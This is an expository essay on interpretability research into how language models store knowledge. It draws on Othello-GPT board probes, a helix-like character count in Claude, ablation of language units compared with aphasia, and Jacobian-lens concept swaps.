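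Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether a transformer distinguishes states that predict the same next token. The process produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. An ideal predictor of this process has 36 possible beliefs, many with identical next-token predictions. The researchers could recover these beliefs only by combining the vectors from all the layers. Distances between the network's states closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the transformer kept such states distinct, even though it could have looked back at earlier tokens instead.

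The match in distances is evidence about format because it shows that similar beliefs have similar vectors. But Shai and colleagues didn't intervene on these vectors, so they showed that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to update its beliefs. The layout isn't strictly necessary, since someone has hand-built a transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without laying out beliefs linearly. The processes were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. In ordinary language, the possible beliefs would need far more dimensions than a model's vectors have, so any such layout would have to be compressed. Shai and colleagues hope their theory will help explain an earlier finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

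### The board inside an Othello network

In a game where both players can see everything, the position on the board determines what can happen next. As Shai and colleagues point out, the ideal predictor's belief is then the board itself. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a representation of the board in Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to continue lists of Othello moves. The network has 25 million parameters, and over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

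In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times after it is placed, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square now.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Non-linear probes did better than linear ones, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler explanation. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) connects this to the network's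 task of playing for both sides in turn.

If the network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than the disc's colour, a linear probe can't recover the colour. Let p be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and let r be +1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then r × p. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of r and p, plus a constant. The disc is black when (r, p) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Any weighted sum has the same average over the two black cases as over the two white cases, so no cut-off can separate black from white. Linear probes worked when the researchers used them to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, even in a network with one layer.

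To test whether the network uses this information, researchers changed it. Suppose the opponent has discs on D4 and D5, the player about to move has one on E4, and C4, D3 and D6 are empty. Playing at C4 is legal because it traps D4. If a researcher changes the network's record of D4 from "yours" to "mine", C4 should become illegal, assuming that no other line makes it legal. D6 should become legal, because a disc there would now trap D5. Li, Hopkins and colleagues made such changes, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Nanda and colleagues achieved similar control by simply adding and subtracting directions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes such experiments to confirm that the board state causes the network's choices.

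That is good evidence that the network has unstated knowledge of the board and uses it. It is less clear whether the knowledge is map-like. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a story in which a listener outside your window calls out legal moves in your game, and you then discover two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches your board. The seeds are a map because neighbouring seeds stand for neighbouring squares. But the probes in the experiments read one square at a time, so they would succeed just as well if the network stored a list of 64 labels in no particular order.

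Camp raises the same issue about a theory that treats a map as a list of symbols with coordinates. The list may contain all the right information, but someone has to calculate which things are near each other, whereas a map shows this directly. A better test of format would check whether the network represents neighbouring squares in related ways, and whether later layers use this. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and conclude that all of them learned the board's layout and represent it in similar ways. Whether the format is closer to a list or a map, it isn't much like a sentence, because each square can only be "mine", "yours" or "empty", and nothing nests inside anything else.

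### Counting characters on a curve

The clearest evidence that a large language model can store knowledge in a form unlike sentences comes from how one predicts line breaks. Court rulings, old emails and source code often have a fixed line width, so a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line ends with "number 13, also called", which brings it to 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the answer is "tin", which brings the line to only 46, so the model writes it on the same line. Tokens don't come labelled with their lengths, and the prompt doesn't state the line width.

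The model first estimates how long the line is. Attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step, roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average number of characters in a token. They then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads are most useful at different points in the line.

A linear probe can recover the character count almost perfectly after the second layer (R² = 0.985). But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, something like a helix, rather than a straight line. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. The researchers could also describe the curve with ten overlapping features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Usually two or three were active at once, and their relative strengths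 gave the position along the curve.

The curve helps with the next step, comparing the count with the line width. Attention compares two vectors by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the count i and the width k were positions on a straight line, the comparison would give something like i × k, which grows with either number and so wouldn't peak when the line is nearly full.

Positions on a circle do have such a peak. Suppose each character moves a point 2° around a circle, and a head turns the count a further 10° before comparing it with the width. The result is

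cos(2i° + 10° − 2k°)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when k − i = 5, with five characters left. This works for every line width. The peak is very broad, though, since the result is still 0.94 with 15 characters left. A second circle with 20° per character, turned to match, gives −0.94 at that point, so the two results cancel out. The second circle would not be enough by itself, because it repeats every 18 characters. Together, the two circles need four dimensions, far fewer than one for every possible count.

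Haiku's curve is more complicated, but the model uses it in much the same way. In the ordinary activations, the vectors for a count and the matching line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Certain attention heads transform both vectors so that their similarity is almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the model represents the space left and the length of the next word along roughly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Given one place with a line break and one without, this boundary ranks the break higher 91% of the time.

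Interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the count from an early layer, the loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break, but only slightly elsewhere. They also subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average vector for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The comparison with a helix is approximate. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that an ideal helix explained 18% of the variation in a model's vectors for counts of 20 to 300 characters. Line breaks were off by an average of 7.3 characters after training the vectors towards that helix, compared with 4.6 after training on the task itself.

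Claude isn't strictly a text-only model, but its ability to break lines probably doesn't depend on images or on training as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found line breaking among the most distinct skills of a text-only model with 70 million parameters. Researchers had also found a rippled helix in GPT-2, though that one represents positions counted in tokens.

### Could these just be local rules?

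A sceptic might say that the Othello network has no model of the board, only a large collection of local rules that usually work. One such rule might be that a certain move is legal if the opponent has just played next to it. High accuracy doesn't rule this out. If sequences record balls going into a box that holds 100, a predictor that always allows another ball is right at 100 of the 101 possible counts without keeping count.

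*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) proposes stricter tests based on longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow exactly the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states and a continuation is possible from only one of them, the model should allow it only there. For example, if two boxes hold up to 100 balls each and contain 40 and 90, the shortest continuation that distinguishes them is eleven more balls, which fit only in the first box. The predictor that always allows another ball fails this test. In Othello, a researcher could compare games that reach the same board, with the same player to move, through different orders of moves.

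Changing the network's record of D4 changed its predictions, which rules out the version of the sceptic's claim in which the rules go straight from the list of moves to the next move. Some predictions may still be made without the record, since Nanda and colleagues found hints of several different circuits for legal moves near the end of the game.

Another version is that the network uses local rules to update the board and then to read moves off it. This may well be true, but the network could still have a model of the board, since someone keeping a scoreboard follows simple rules too. Haiku, for example, builds its character count from rough estimates about average tokens, but a single curve then feeds the decision to break the line.

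The patchwork still matters because it can fail in unusual cases. In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks a point from which it can make sense to start counting characters. When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into the aluminium prompt without changing the line's length, some heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly from code. Yuan and Søgaard found similarity between Othello models, but this doesn't show how consistent those models are, because different models could learn the same shortcuts. Vafa's tests measure consistency more directly than probes or next-move accuracy do.

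### What a sentence could still state

As with the circle of weekdays, a sentence can express what Haiku's curve represents. "This line has 46 characters" is even more precise than the curve. Probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to pick out the exact count were typically off by about five characters, so the model's own state is closer to "about 46". A short sentence can also express that B and C are equally likely, and 64 short sentences can describe an Othello board. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that models store this knowledge in a form unlike sentences, but not that sentences can't express it.

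| Finding | What it shows about content | What it shows about format |
|---|---|---|
| Probes read each Othello square | The network has information about the whole board | Little, since a list of labels would also work |
| Editing a square changes the predicted moves | The network uses that information | Researchers can change squares separately |
| Distances between vectors match distances between beliefs | The vectors contain the probabilities of hidden states | Similar beliefs lie close together |
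| Attention heads turn the count curve to match the line width | The model compares the line's length with its limit | The model makes use of the curve's shape |

A sentence can state the content, but this doesn't show that the model stores a sentence. Whether Haiku could report its character count if asked is a separate question. Haugeland would add that the sentence and the curve represent the number in different ways, so their contents aren't strictly identical. Even so, someone who reads the sentence learns how long the line is, which is the only information the model needs from the curve.

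These findings don't show that a language model stores everything in such formats. Counts, probabilities and board positions suit them because they have a natural arrangement in space. A sentence like "Everyone at the party owed money to someone who had already left" doesn't suit them, because it leaves open who the people are and how many there were, which a flat map can't do. A model that draws the right conclusions from such sentences needs some way to represent them, and neither the Othello experiments nor the character-counting curve shows what it is.

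## Knowledge that survives when language processing is disabled

A model could represent a character count as a position on a curve and still be unable to use the count without the parts that read and write sentences. Neurologists can study a similar question in people, because a stroke sometimes destroys much of a person's language but spares other abilities.

### Thinking after losing language

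*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) summarises studies of people with aphasia (loss of language from brain damage) whose damage is limited to the brain's language areas. They have severe difficulty with language but can mostly still calculate, reason and work out what other people believe. Consistent with this, brain scans show that the same areas respond much more to language than to arithmetic or music.

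Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, use this kind of evidence to argue that modern humans use language to communicate and don't think in it. The evidence is a double dissociation: some people lose language but can still think, while others have impaired thinking but keep their language.

The evidence that two abilities are separate is weaker when some patients lose only the first but none lose only the second. Suppose that following a complicated sentence takes 80% of some shared mental resource, and adding two numbers takes 40%. Damage that leaves 60% of the resource will destroy the first ability and spare the second, even though no part of the brain serves only one of them. But this explanation can't account for a patient who can follow the sentence but can't add, because anyone with too little of the resource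 to add would also have too little to follow the sentence.

*Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease* reports a double dissociation of this kind. People with Broca's aphasia had trouble putting one sentence inside another, as in "She thinks that he is lying", but could still infer other people's thoughts and express them in simple clauses. People with moderate Alzheimer's disease could still build such sentences but had become worse at inferring what others were thinking.

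Researchers disagree, though, about how far thought survives the loss of language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that most of the well-known cases are people who struggle with grammar but can still match single words to pictures. Patients with more severe impairments, who couldn't produce meaningful language or match words to pictures, reasoned poorly. The paper proposes that the patients who do well can reason because they still have some inner speech.

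Another review, *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, describes similar evidence from studies by Baldo and coworkers. Stroke patients who scored lower on comprehension and naming also tended to score lower on non-verbal puzzles, and those with aphasia did especially badly on puzzles that require relational reasoning. However, a large stroke can damage neighbouring areas that serve different abilities, so the correlation doesn't show that reasoning needs language.

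Aphasia also reveals little about how people acquire knowledge. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts. An adult who can still multiply after a stroke may have learned the tables by reciting them. Likewise, if a text-only model can use some knowledge after its language processing is ablated, it still acquired that knowledge from text.

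### Looking for a language network in a model

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues did the same with language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded every entry, or unit, of the vectors that each layer passes on. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, for a total of 131,072. They ranked the units by how much more strongly they responded to sentences than to non-words, and set the top 1% to zero.

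Given "The quick brown fox", intact Mistral-7B continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its top language units, it repeated "fool", while removing the same number of random units left the continuation unchanged. Across ten models, removing even the top 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) gives another possible explanation. Some units in these models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even recording those values imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. A method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to select these units, so removing the units it selects could break the whole model rather than just its language processing. The random comparison doesn't rule this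 out, because a random 1% of units will include few of these outliers.

The method has also failed to carry over to other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues searched for reasoning units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for theory-of-mind units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found signs of specialised units in only a few of the ten models. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, 2025) then tested 11 language models and five that also accept images, with up to 90 billion parameters.

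In that larger test, removing the most active units did not do significantly more damage than removing random ones. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did more harm than removing the most active. Removing units chosen with the sums even affected theory of mind more than removing those chosen with the false-belief stories. These results show that a unit's strong response to a task is a poor guide to whether the task depends on it, though they don't directly refute the language result, which Jamaa and colleagues didn't retest.

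### Grammar and reasoning in separate circuits

"Language processing" can be defined narrowly or broadly. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meanings. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which includes reasoning, knowing facts, tracking a situation and understanding people. The paper defines formal competence by what the human language network computes, so whether a model has the same division is an open question.

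Hanna and colleagues tested this on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and no training as assistants. The formal tasks included choosing between "is" and "are", and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The functional tasks included naming the capital of France and remembering which box holds an apple. For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task almost as well as the whole. To test a circuit, they gave everything outside it activations from a different input and calculated its faithfulness,

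F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the whole model's score, m_∅ its score on the different input, and m_C the score with only the circuit intact. For "The keys on the cabinet", the score is the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one. Suppose the model scores 0.8, falls to −0.8 when "keys" becomes "key", and scores 0.56 with only the circuit intact. Then F is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85, which is the level Hanna and colleagues required.

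Overlap here is the fraction of two circuits' combined connections that appear in both. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for pairs of one formal and one functional task. Even the formal circuits had little in common with each other, which counts against a single language region. Every circuit also included all the model's MLPs, so grammar and reasoning share many components at that scale.

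A different measure gave some support for a division between formal and functional tasks. When Hanna and colleagues used one task's circuit to do another task, the median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones. Between formal and functional tasks, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. All these figures are far below 0.85, but grouping the tasks by which circuits could do them separated the formal tasks from the rest.

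The line between formal and functional knowledge is also unclear in places. Knowing that roses are a type of flower counts as formal because it is part of word meaning, while knowing that Paris is the capital of France counts as functional. But when Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by overlap, the task about roses fell into the same group as the functional tasks about boxes and coloured objects. If ablating the formal parts of a model left it unable to identify roses as flowers, researchers could disagree about whether it had lost language or knowledge.

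### The strongest evidence so far

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, report much clearer separation in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four groups: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They scored every MLP neuron by multiplying two numbers,

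(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and also influences the output.

Each test took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and replaced their activations on a problem from another task with those they would have on the alternative version of that problem. Neurons chosen with one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 percentage points on average, and on tasks in the other groups by less than 0.5. Neurons chosen with the other groups' tasks lowered accuracy on language tasks by only about 0.4 points, which makes the result a double dissociation. The models' answers also fit this pattern. Disrupting language neurons produced grammatical errors but largely preserved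 the reasoning, while disrupting physical-reasoning neurons produced wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

But this replacement doesn't fully disable a neuron. Suppose a language neuron has the value 3 whenever the model reads a sum, and arithmetic depends on that value. Replacing the neuron's value for "86 + 15 =" with its value for "86 + 16 =" then changes nothing, because both are 3. The near-zero loss in arithmetic shows that language neurons don't encode what distinguishes one sum from another, but arithmetic may still depend on them.

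Han and colleagues also tried setting neurons to zero or to their average value, which avoids this problem. In Qwen2.5-32B, setting the language neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 points on other tasks. With average values, the losses were 6.2 and 0.6 points. Both methods still reduced accuracy more on language tasks than on other tasks, but the model kept most of its language ability.

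Removing these neurons probably also left the model's ability to read largely intact. Han and colleagues scored each neuron only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, so their method could miss neurons that help the model read earlier words. They suggest that language processing in the early layers prepares the problem for reasoning later on. A model that makes grammatical errors but still understands the question resembles the aphasia patients who do well on reasoning tests and can still match words to pictures. Neither case shows whether reasoning would survive if comprehension were lost too.

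The measured overlap also depends on how many neurons are counted. Within each of the four groups, tasks shared on average 12.9% of their top 0.1% of neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different groups. When Han and colleagues widened the selection to the top 5%, the figures were 14.1% and 10.2%. The most important neurons are therefore fairly specialised, but tasks also share many less important ones. This may explain part of the disagreement with Hanna and colleagues, whose circuits had to be large enough to recover most of a task's performance. The two teams also studied models of very different sizes. They disagree about grammar as well. In Han and colleagues' data, language tasks shared about ten times as many top neurons with each other as with other tasks. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) likewise supports a common mechanism for at least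 one part of grammar.

### Separating memory from reasoning

Researchers can edit a model's weights instead of its activations. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) separates memorised material from more general abilities by measuring how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a small move δ, the loss rises by about ½λδ², where λ is the curvature.

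Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on every text. A second direction is used only to recite one memorised passage, which makes up one text in 10,000. Its curvature is 100 on that passage and zero on all other texts, so its average curvature is 0.01, a hundredth of the first direction's. An edit that keeps only directions with high average curvature will therefore remove the model's ability to recite the passage and preserve what many texts have in common.

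The edited language models recited much less of their training text but still wrote coherently. Their arithmetic and factual recall worsened disproportionately. They largely kept their ability to answer questions from a supplied text and to reason logically without numbers, and these abilities sometimes improved.

The edit damaged knowledge and left language working, so some facts depend on weights that fluent writing doesn't need. This is the less useful half of a dissociation here, because testing whether those facts could survive without language would require damaging language and checking whether the facts remain. The results also divide abilities differently from those of Han and colleagues, who found that arithmetic and logic share neurons. Both findings can be right, because the same neuron can take part in two tasks through different combinations of weights.

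### When the test itself needs language

A doctor can test a person with aphasia using a written sum or a set of pictures, and accept pointing as an answer, but a text-only model can take a test only through tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task posed in words. If such a model can't name the capital of France, it may have lost the fact or only the ability to read the question. If it answers correctly, removing the units left it with enough language ability to read the question.

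Digits or game moves offer a way to test a model that can no longer read English. It might still complete "25 + 3 =" or continue a chess record. This assumes that the parts of the model that process language don't also process digits and moves. AlKhamissi and colleagues give this assumption some support, as they found that their language units responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences. However, Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for simple sums in Llama-3 8B that overlapped slightly with the grammar circuits, as did the circuit for a task that only required the model to repeat a random token.

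Digits are useful only if the model processes them using the same knowledge it uses when it reads words. The invented model that stored 7 × 8 = 56 separately from "seven times eight" would not. Han and colleagues found that real models use many of the same neurons for sums in either notation, which is some evidence that they do. However, most knowledge has no notation apart from words. A model could give the location of Paris as two numbers, but the question would still have to name Paris.

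After disabling the parts of a model that produce words, a researcher can use a probe to read the answer from the activations. The probe should be trained on the intact model, because one trained on the damaged model might find information that the model never used in that form. The probe also mustn't be able to compute the answer itself. A linear probe can add two numbers that the activations hold separately, but it generally can't multiply them, so multiplication is a better test than addition. The model still has to read the question, and the probe can't show that the model uses the answer.

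Schwettmann and colleagues studied a system in which a linear layer passes an image model's output to GPT-J, which was trained only on text. With this system, a researcher could use a picture instead of a written question, by disabling GPT-J's language parts, showing it three horses and checking whether it still produces the digit 3. This assumes that the picture reaches the model's knowledge without passing through the language parts, which is doubtful. GPT-J itself turns the layer's output into words, so the picture may take much the same route as a sentence. The image model might also have done the counting, so the test would need a question that can't be answered from the picture alone, such as how many legs the three horses have in total.

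### What an ablation can break by accident

Disabling language can damage other knowledge even if the model processes the two separately. One reason is that a network can store more features than it has perpendicular directions, so the features overlap. Suppose arithmetic uses one direction of length 1, and language uses 50 directions perpendicular to each other. If the arithmetic direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of them, removing all 50 leaves it with a length of

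√(1 − 50 × 0.1²) = √0.5 ≈ 0.71

and the arithmetic signal is nearly 30% weaker. Each overlap is tiny, but together they could make arithmetic appear to depend on language.

Another reason is that an ablation can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a unit always has a value between 4 and 6. Setting it to zero puts it far outside that range, and later layers may fail for that reason alone. Setting it to its average of 5 is a smaller change, but setting several units to their averages may still produce an unusual combination. Using values from another real input is the most natural method, but it preserves whatever the two inputs have in common, as with the two sums. None of these methods is reliable alone, so a convincing result should hold for all three.

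Apparent survival can also be misleading, because a network may rebuild what an ablation removed, as Ouro-2.6B tends to do on its later passes. Researchers therefore have to check that language processing is still disabled at the end of the run. They also have to check that the ablation disables language processing in the first place. Gurnee and colleagues removed directions linked to particular words in Claude, but a model might still parse sentences without those directions.

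### Results that would settle the question

A good experiment would disable the model's ability to read and write sentences, then give it two tests written in digits. In one, the model would copy a number, which requires no knowledge of arithmetic and so shows whether it can still take a test. In the other, it would multiply two numbers.

| Sentences | Copying digits | Multiplying | Most likely conclusion |
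|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Works | The knowledge is separable |
| Fails | Works | Fails | The knowledge depends on the disabled parts, or overlaps with them |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The ablation disabled the test |
| Mostly works | Works | Works | The ablation was too weak |

The result in the first row would establish separability only if it held across different ablation methods and the model showed no sign of having rebuilt its language processing. A second ablation should stop the model from multiplying but leave its language intact, to rule out the possibility that multiplying is just the easier task. Researchers should also show that the intact model uses the same knowledge for questions in words, for example by editing a stored product and checking that the answers change in both notations.

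The result in the second row would refute separability if it passed similar checks. Multiplication should decline along with language as the ablation grows, even when the researcher avoids directions that overlap with arithmetic. Restoring only the language parts should also restore multiplication, and no choice of language parts should produce the result in the first row.

The existing experiments don't show either result. AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled language so thoroughly that they could no longer use written questions to test other knowledge, while Han and colleagues' models could still read the questions. Their tasks already include sums in digits, so a natural next step would be to remove language neurons until a model can no longer follow a written instruction, then test whether it can still do the sums.

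## Knowledge a model uses but does not report

People with no brain damage also have knowledge they can't put into words. Most English speakers say "a lovely little old car" and would never say "an old little lovely car", but few can state the rule they are following, even though it is simple enough to print in a textbook.

### States below belief

In "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978), Stephen Stich named the states behind such abilities "subdoxastic", meaning "below belief". People can normally say what they believe, but they can't report their subdoxastic states. They can also combine their beliefs freely to draw conclusions, while subdoxastic states are largely cut off from this reasoning. Suppose your brain uses a certain rule to process English, and you believe that if English has this rule, then Chomsky is wrong. If you also believed that English has the rule, you would conclude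 that Chomsky is wrong, but merely having the rule stored in your brain doesn't lead you to that conclusion.

Gareth Evans made a similar distinction in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). A man who believes that a powder is poisonous can avoid it, lock it away from his children or put it in an enemy's tea. A rat that once fell ill after eating it may do no more than avoid it. Evans held that a belief can serve many projects, whereas tacit knowledge, like the rat's, serves only one.

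Evans also asked what could show that someone tacitly knows one set of rules rather than another that gives the same results. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while another learned the meanings of the 20 words and a way to combine them. Both understand the same sentences, but if an injury destroys one stored meaning in each speaker, the first stops understanding one sentence and the second stops understanding all ten that contain the lost word.

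Martin Davies later developed this into a general condition. Roughly, someone tacitly knows a rule only if a single internal state helps to cause all the performances that the rule would explain. Davies denied that neural networks could meet this condition, but Céline Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that language models can. Her conclusion does not settle what such a model can report, because the same state could also affect what the model says about the subject.

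A text-only model only produces tokens, so a report must be defined more narrowly than an output. A model that continues a Spanish passage in Spanish uses its knowledge of the language but makes no statement about it. It reports the language if it answers "Spanish" when asked which language the passage is in. If it names a Spanish-speaking author when asked for one who wrote in the passage's language, it has combined the language with other knowledge. Researchers can therefore test for both of Stich's features by changing an internal state and checking which of these outputs change.

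### The Jacobian lens and J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ran tests of this kind, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first needed a way to find states that can affect what a model says. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would change the model's output, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they computed the matrix

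J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one. E is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, they calculated

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where W_U is the unembedding, norm is the model's usual rescaling before it, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The result ranks every token by how strongly the activation disposes the model to say it. If J_ℓ is replaced by the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the formula becomes the logit lens.

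The average separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect that depends on context. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "lightning" by 2 in a story about storms and by 1 in an article about electricity. The average is 1.5, so the lens links this direction to "lightning". A push in another direction raises the score by 2 in the story but lowers it by 2 in the article. The average is 0, so the lens does not link this direction to the word, even though the push changes the score in both texts.

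Each token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so unrestricted weighted sums of these vectors might produce any activation. J-space therefore includes only sums of a few vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights.

For example, suppose there are three word directions in two dimensions, at 0°, 45° and 90°, and only one can be used at a time. J-space is then three rays, and an activation at 60° lies outside it. The nearest point in J-space is on the 45° ray, and the difference between the activation and that point is the activation's non-J-space part. This difference is perpendicular to the 45° ray but not to the 90° ray, so the non-J-space part can still be partly aligned with a word direction.

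In Claude, J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations. The lens gave readable results only after a little over a third of the network's layers. In the last few layers, the directions mostly reflected the next token.

### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues exchanged two concepts by measuring how much of each word direction an activation contained and switching the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. An activation with 3 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby" would end up with 0.5 of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby". When they asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before Claude answered. After the swap, Claude answered "rugby".

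This result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions that make a model say particular words. A better test starts with a concept's full representation. The researchers recorded the activation just before Claude answered a prompt to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the remainder into a J-space part, made from 16 word directions, and everything else. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance.

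They swapped each part in the naming task and counted how often the swapped-in item reached the model's top five answers. Swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remaining part succeeded in 5%, compared with 88% for swapping the word directions themselves.

These figures show that, for changes of equal size, the J-space directions control the report far better than the other directions. The experiment rescaled every change to the same magnitude. The J-space part, with 6.5% of the variance, is normally about a quarter as long as the other part, so rescaling made it nearly four times as large relative to the rest. The figures therefore do not show that this 6–7% of the representation has nearly all the control over the report at its natural size.

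Reasoning provides a test whose result doesn't follow from how the lens is defined. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify a spider, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such two-hop questions, the researchers built a representation of the hidden step from other prompts that implied it, again without using the lens, and split it in the same way. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fit the new step ranked first.

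| Test | Swap J-space part | Swap the rest | Swap the rest, with J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item (new item in top five) | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-hop question (new answer ranked first) | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the last column, the researchers kept the concept's J-space values from the original run at every layer. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that swapping the part of the concept outside J-space worked mostly by changing J-space in later layers. A concept could therefore lie largely outside J-space and still depend on it to influence the answer.

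In the two-hop results, swaps of the hidden step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", so swapping it changes the answer directly. If that were the case, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at about the same depth.

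A model can also use a single concept to answer several kinds of question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, highlights a swap of "France" for "China" that changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. This fits Evans's view that a belief can serve many projects. But across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap put the answer for the new concept first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

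### When a swap changes the answer but not the behaviour

To look for unreported knowledge, the researchers gave Claude passages in a particular language and varied the task. With a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. Claude then identified the language as French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its answer for the pre-euro currency changed from the peseta to the franc. But when Claude had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the text.

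Across eight passages, the model's reports and inferences changed on nearly every trial, while its continuations and its detection of odd sentences hardly changed. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks, so the tasks differed in whether the model relied on it. This closely matches Stich's description, because whatever state keeps Claude writing in Spanish neither determines what Claude says about the language nor enters into its inferences about authors and currencies.

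However, the experiment doesn't show where that state is. The swap changed only the question, so Claude could still use the original passage, including any J-space content there, to continue it. To show that the continuation doesn't depend on J-space at all, a researcher would also have to make the swap throughout the passage.

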